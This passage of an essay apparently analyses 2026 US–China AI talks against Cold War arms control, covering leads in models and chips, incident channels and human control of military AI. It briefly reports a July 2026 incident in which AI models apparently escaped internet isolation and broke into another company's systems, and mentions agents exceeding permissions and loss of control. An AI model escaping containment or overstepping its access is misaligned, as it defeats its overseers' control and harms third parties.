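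The other half of the claim fits 1972 too, because Soviet leaders may have doubted they could win a race in defences. The claim is hard to disprove, because whenever a weaker country signs a treaty, one can say that it had given up hope of winning.

Milder agreements did not need parity. In 1963 the United States was still well ahead in ICBMs, but it set up a hotline with the Soviet Union, and the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither agreement made the United States give up its lead, so they do not contradict Mahmood.

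### The size of the American lead in AI

The American lead looks small or very large depending on the measure. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business website Huxiu, quotes figures from Stanford University's AI Index that make the two countries nearly equal. In a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means that people would choose the American model's answer about 55 per cent of the time. Mahmood's figures show a much larger lead, particularly in chips.

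| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference between the best models | About 55 to 45 in favour of the American model | Huxiu |
| Top 20 models in a September 2026 ranking | Seven or eight Chinese, but the top six American | Huxiu |
| Use through OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers | Chinese models handle about three times as much text as American ones | Huxiu |
| Time by which Chinese companies trail | 6 to 12 months | Mahmood |
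| China's own output of AI computing power | About 4 per cent of American output | Mahmood |

These figures can all be right. People asking everyday questions may not notice the difference between two good models, and developers often choose a cheaper one. The lead in chips matters more for the next generation of models, because the largest training runs need so many chips. But Mahmood writes that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or use remotely, so the lead also depends on how well Washington enforces its export controls.

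Americans often think their lead over China in AI is smaller than tests suggest. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, while people in Washington kept talking as if China were catching up or winning. Qian thinks these people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and count advantages that matter little to the most advanced models.

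### Negotiating from a longer lead

Mahmood reports that unnamed American policymakers want to extend the US lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating. Under this plan, tighter export controls would slow China until its leaders preferred an immediate deal to a more lopsided one later.

Amodei also wants the largest possible lead, but his reason is that it would let American companies slow down safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, a policy of getting ahead first can postpone any limit indefinitely.

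The opposite argument is that a country has the most to offer while it is ahead, and the Cold War gives this some support. Safeguard was useful in the negotiations because the Soviet Union feared what American engineers might make of it. The United States kept its lead in MIRVs instead of trading it away, and the Soviet Union later had more warheads on land-based missiles. A ban might have prevented that, but Soviet leaders had reason to be wary, since a ban on testing would have left only the Americans with a weapon they knew would work.

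Today the United States could offer China easier access to chips, but this offer may lose value. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. However, he thought China's chip industry was "probably many years behind".

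Suppose that country A leads country B by 12 months and that a treaty would freeze the gap there. Without a treaty, the gap will either grow to 24 months or close completely. Suppose also that both governments care only about the gap. If they both give it a 60 per cent chance of growing, they expect it to average 14.4 months, so the treaty would benefit B and hurt A. If they both put the chance at 40 per cent, they expect an average of 9.6 months, and B would refuse. The treaty cannot benefit both governments if they share a forecast.

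Now suppose both also think racing is dangerous, and each would accept a gap six months worse for itself to avoid it. A will sign if it expects the gap without a treaty to average less than 18 months, and B will sign if it expects more than 6. So both will sign if they agree that the chance of the gap growing is between 25 and 75 per cent.

A and B can reach an agreement without being equal, but they need a shared fear and similar forecasts. If A, which is ahead, puts the chance of the gap growing at 80 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent, neither will sign. Rough equality may have helped in 1972 by making it harder for either government to expect a runaway lead. If A widened its lead first, B might come to accept A's forecast. But if both put the chance at 80 per cent, B will want the treaty and A will refuse it, which is the problem Qian found in Washington.

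A belief that the winner takes everything would make an agreement much harder. Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, The Epoch Times). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. A leader who believes this is unlikely to give up six months of a lead to avoid an accident that may never happen, and a government that is behind in AI cannot accept a freeze that would make it the permanent loser. The same belief underlies MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage. In 1972, by contrast, neither government had an ABM system that it expected to decide the Cold War.

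### Chinese views of restraint

In autumn 2026 Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, told the Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, that the United States and China should set aside their distrust and learn from Cold War arms control. The director of a Fudan University institute on cyberspace governance took the comparison seriously in a reply in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. He or she agreed that each country should recognise the other's legitimate security interests and accept limits that bind both.

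But the Fudan director warned that "arms control" could become a name for one-sided limits that wrote the American lead into international rules. The article cited a mid-October order from the US Department of Homeland Security for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, and insisted that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technology. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to distrust a freeze in 1967, when it was behind.

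The Fudan director suggested starting with rules for reporting incidents, emergency contacts, human control over critical systems, and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves.

Other Chinese experts also accept safety measures but reject a slowdown. Amodei and Altman published new warnings about the pace of AI on 30 November, and DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several government advisers answered them at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might go beyond their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where companies must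 meet safety standards and report incidents but can keep building better aircraft. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to help improve itself but did not think slowing down was the right response.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thought in September that an alert system for AI incidents was technically feasible if it bound both sides equally. In Phoenix TV's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026), he advised against seeking a comprehensive deal yet and proposed handling different issues on separate tracks.

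China's main grievance is chips. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had ruled out discussing those restrictions. Kosygin made a similar complaint in 1967, when he objected that the Americans wanted to limit defences without considering the whole arms race.

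These opinions come mostly from state media and government advisers, so they are a better guide to what Beijing will say in public than to what its leaders think. Kosygin said different things in public and in private. But if Chinese leaders share these views, the parity claim describes their position on limits to training fairly well, since China is behind and does not want to stop while behind.

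### The agreements of September and November 2026

In spring 2026, months before the talks, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship, according to Huxiu's account of a CNN report. During the American military campaign against Iran, an intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study the ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before officials met in New York, but neither government has linked the incident to the talks.

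Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the New York meeting, where the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump then received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes. But both governments published commitments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews,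 2026) quotes both commitments. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system.

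Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. China's news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

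Much was still undecided in early December:

| Step | What the governments had settled | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Bessent and He lead it, within the trade talks | The results of the round planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Both governments published the commitment | Who staffs it, which incidents count and what follows an alert |
| Human control of military AI | An oral understanding, as Bessent described it | What counts as a "major" action, what a human must approve and how anyone would check |
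| Memorandum on preventing military accidents | Beijing announced it after the September summit | The final text |

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from before the meeting, gives the date as 27 November. By early December it was not clear whether the session had produced anything, so the understanding Bessent described is the main known result of the autumn's second round of diplomacy. That understanding is loose enough that a commander who approved a whole operation and one who approved each strike could both claim to have kept a human involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

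The competition over chips continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, Congress planned to add proposals to the annual defence bill in December that would track licensed chips and close loopholes in cloud services.

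### Why these steps are not arms control

The political scientist Erica Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand and contact each other, which makes them less likely to start a war by mistake. In War on the Rocks (2026), she argues that the new arrangements are not arms control because they restrain neither country's AI development and leave the balance of power unchanged. They also include no means of verification or enforcement.

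Unlike the AI dialogue, the ABM Treaty had rules on monitoring and a commission for complaints. It also restricted what both countries could build, whereas governments that join the dialogue can train any model they like.

Lonergan thinks confidence-building is more realistic for now. Great powers have shown little appetite for new arms control treaties since New START expired, and both Washington and Beijing are uncertain how much military advantage AI will bring. A hotline requires a much smaller commitment. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misjudging each other. In 1987 they added nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American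 election.

A closer precedent for the AI channel may be the agreement to prevent naval incidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed at the same Moscow summit as the ABM Treaty. It did not limit the number of ships. Lonergan also notes that a broken confidence-building promise can serve as a warning, since a rival that stops reporting may be preparing something.

A government can easily abandon these measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. That could happen with a channel that has no agreed alert thresholds. Huxiu reports that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing does not want Washington to decide alone.

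### Shared exposure to accidents

The risk of accidents and loss of control comes closest to giving the United States and China the kind of shared interest that mutual vulnerability gave the Cold War superpowers. Neither country can fully protect itself from a dangerous system that escapes from the other's labs. The false report about the cargo ship could have led the two countries to fight, even though only the Americans had used the chatbot.

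The Fudan director made the same argument, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such risks do not depend on the developer's country. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, also warned in November that humans might not keep control of a system far more capable than they are.

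Each government has a reason to help the other with safety, because an AI disaster in one country could harm both. Suppose that AI projects in each country have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing such a disaster, so that the total risk is almost 4 per cent. Country A could cut the total to about 3 per cent either by halving its own risk or by giving country B a testing method that halves B's. A might therefore share the method with its rival even if B gave nothing in return.

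But a testing method might also help B release better products sooner, which could shrink A's lead. The two governments may also fear different things. Lonergan writes that Beijing sees AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, and Washington has no reason to reduce the threat to the Party.

Shared exposure also does not deter anyone the way retaliation does. A Soviet leader considering a first strike could expect the United States to retaliate, whereas the harm from an AI accident would not fall specifically on the government that took the greater risk. Each government can hope the accident will not happen, or will happen in the other country, while it keeps all the benefits of moving faster. Both governments also disagree with many AI researchers about the danger. Trump called AI "almost completely good" at the Shenzhen summit, and Gao Wen put development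 first.

Governments can probably keep communication about accidents separate from their wider rivalry. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American models, and China still joined the first AI dialogue twelve days later. The DeepSeek ban and the new chip rules did not stop the diplomacy either. The ABM Treaty also went ahead after Nixon mined Haiphong harbour, although he had hoped to link arms control to Soviet behaviour in Vietnam.

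But the thaw in US–Chinese relations in 2026 also helped. Trump and Xi had met three times that year and were due to meet again in Miami in December. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted "strategic stability", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry has tied the AI dialogue to this improvement in relations. No serious crisis has yet tested the arrangement.

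Limits on training would be much harder to separate from the rivalry. Any such limit would require counting chips, and Washington is using its control over chips to stay ahead. China would want export controls on the agenda, but the United States has kept them off it. If China opened its data centres to inspectors, it would also show them how well it had got around those controls.

The incident channel has a smaller but more immediate problem. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a tariff dispute could interrupt it just when an accident made it necessary. Giving the channel to military or emergency officials, who could answer it at any hour, would make it easier to keep open during a dispute.
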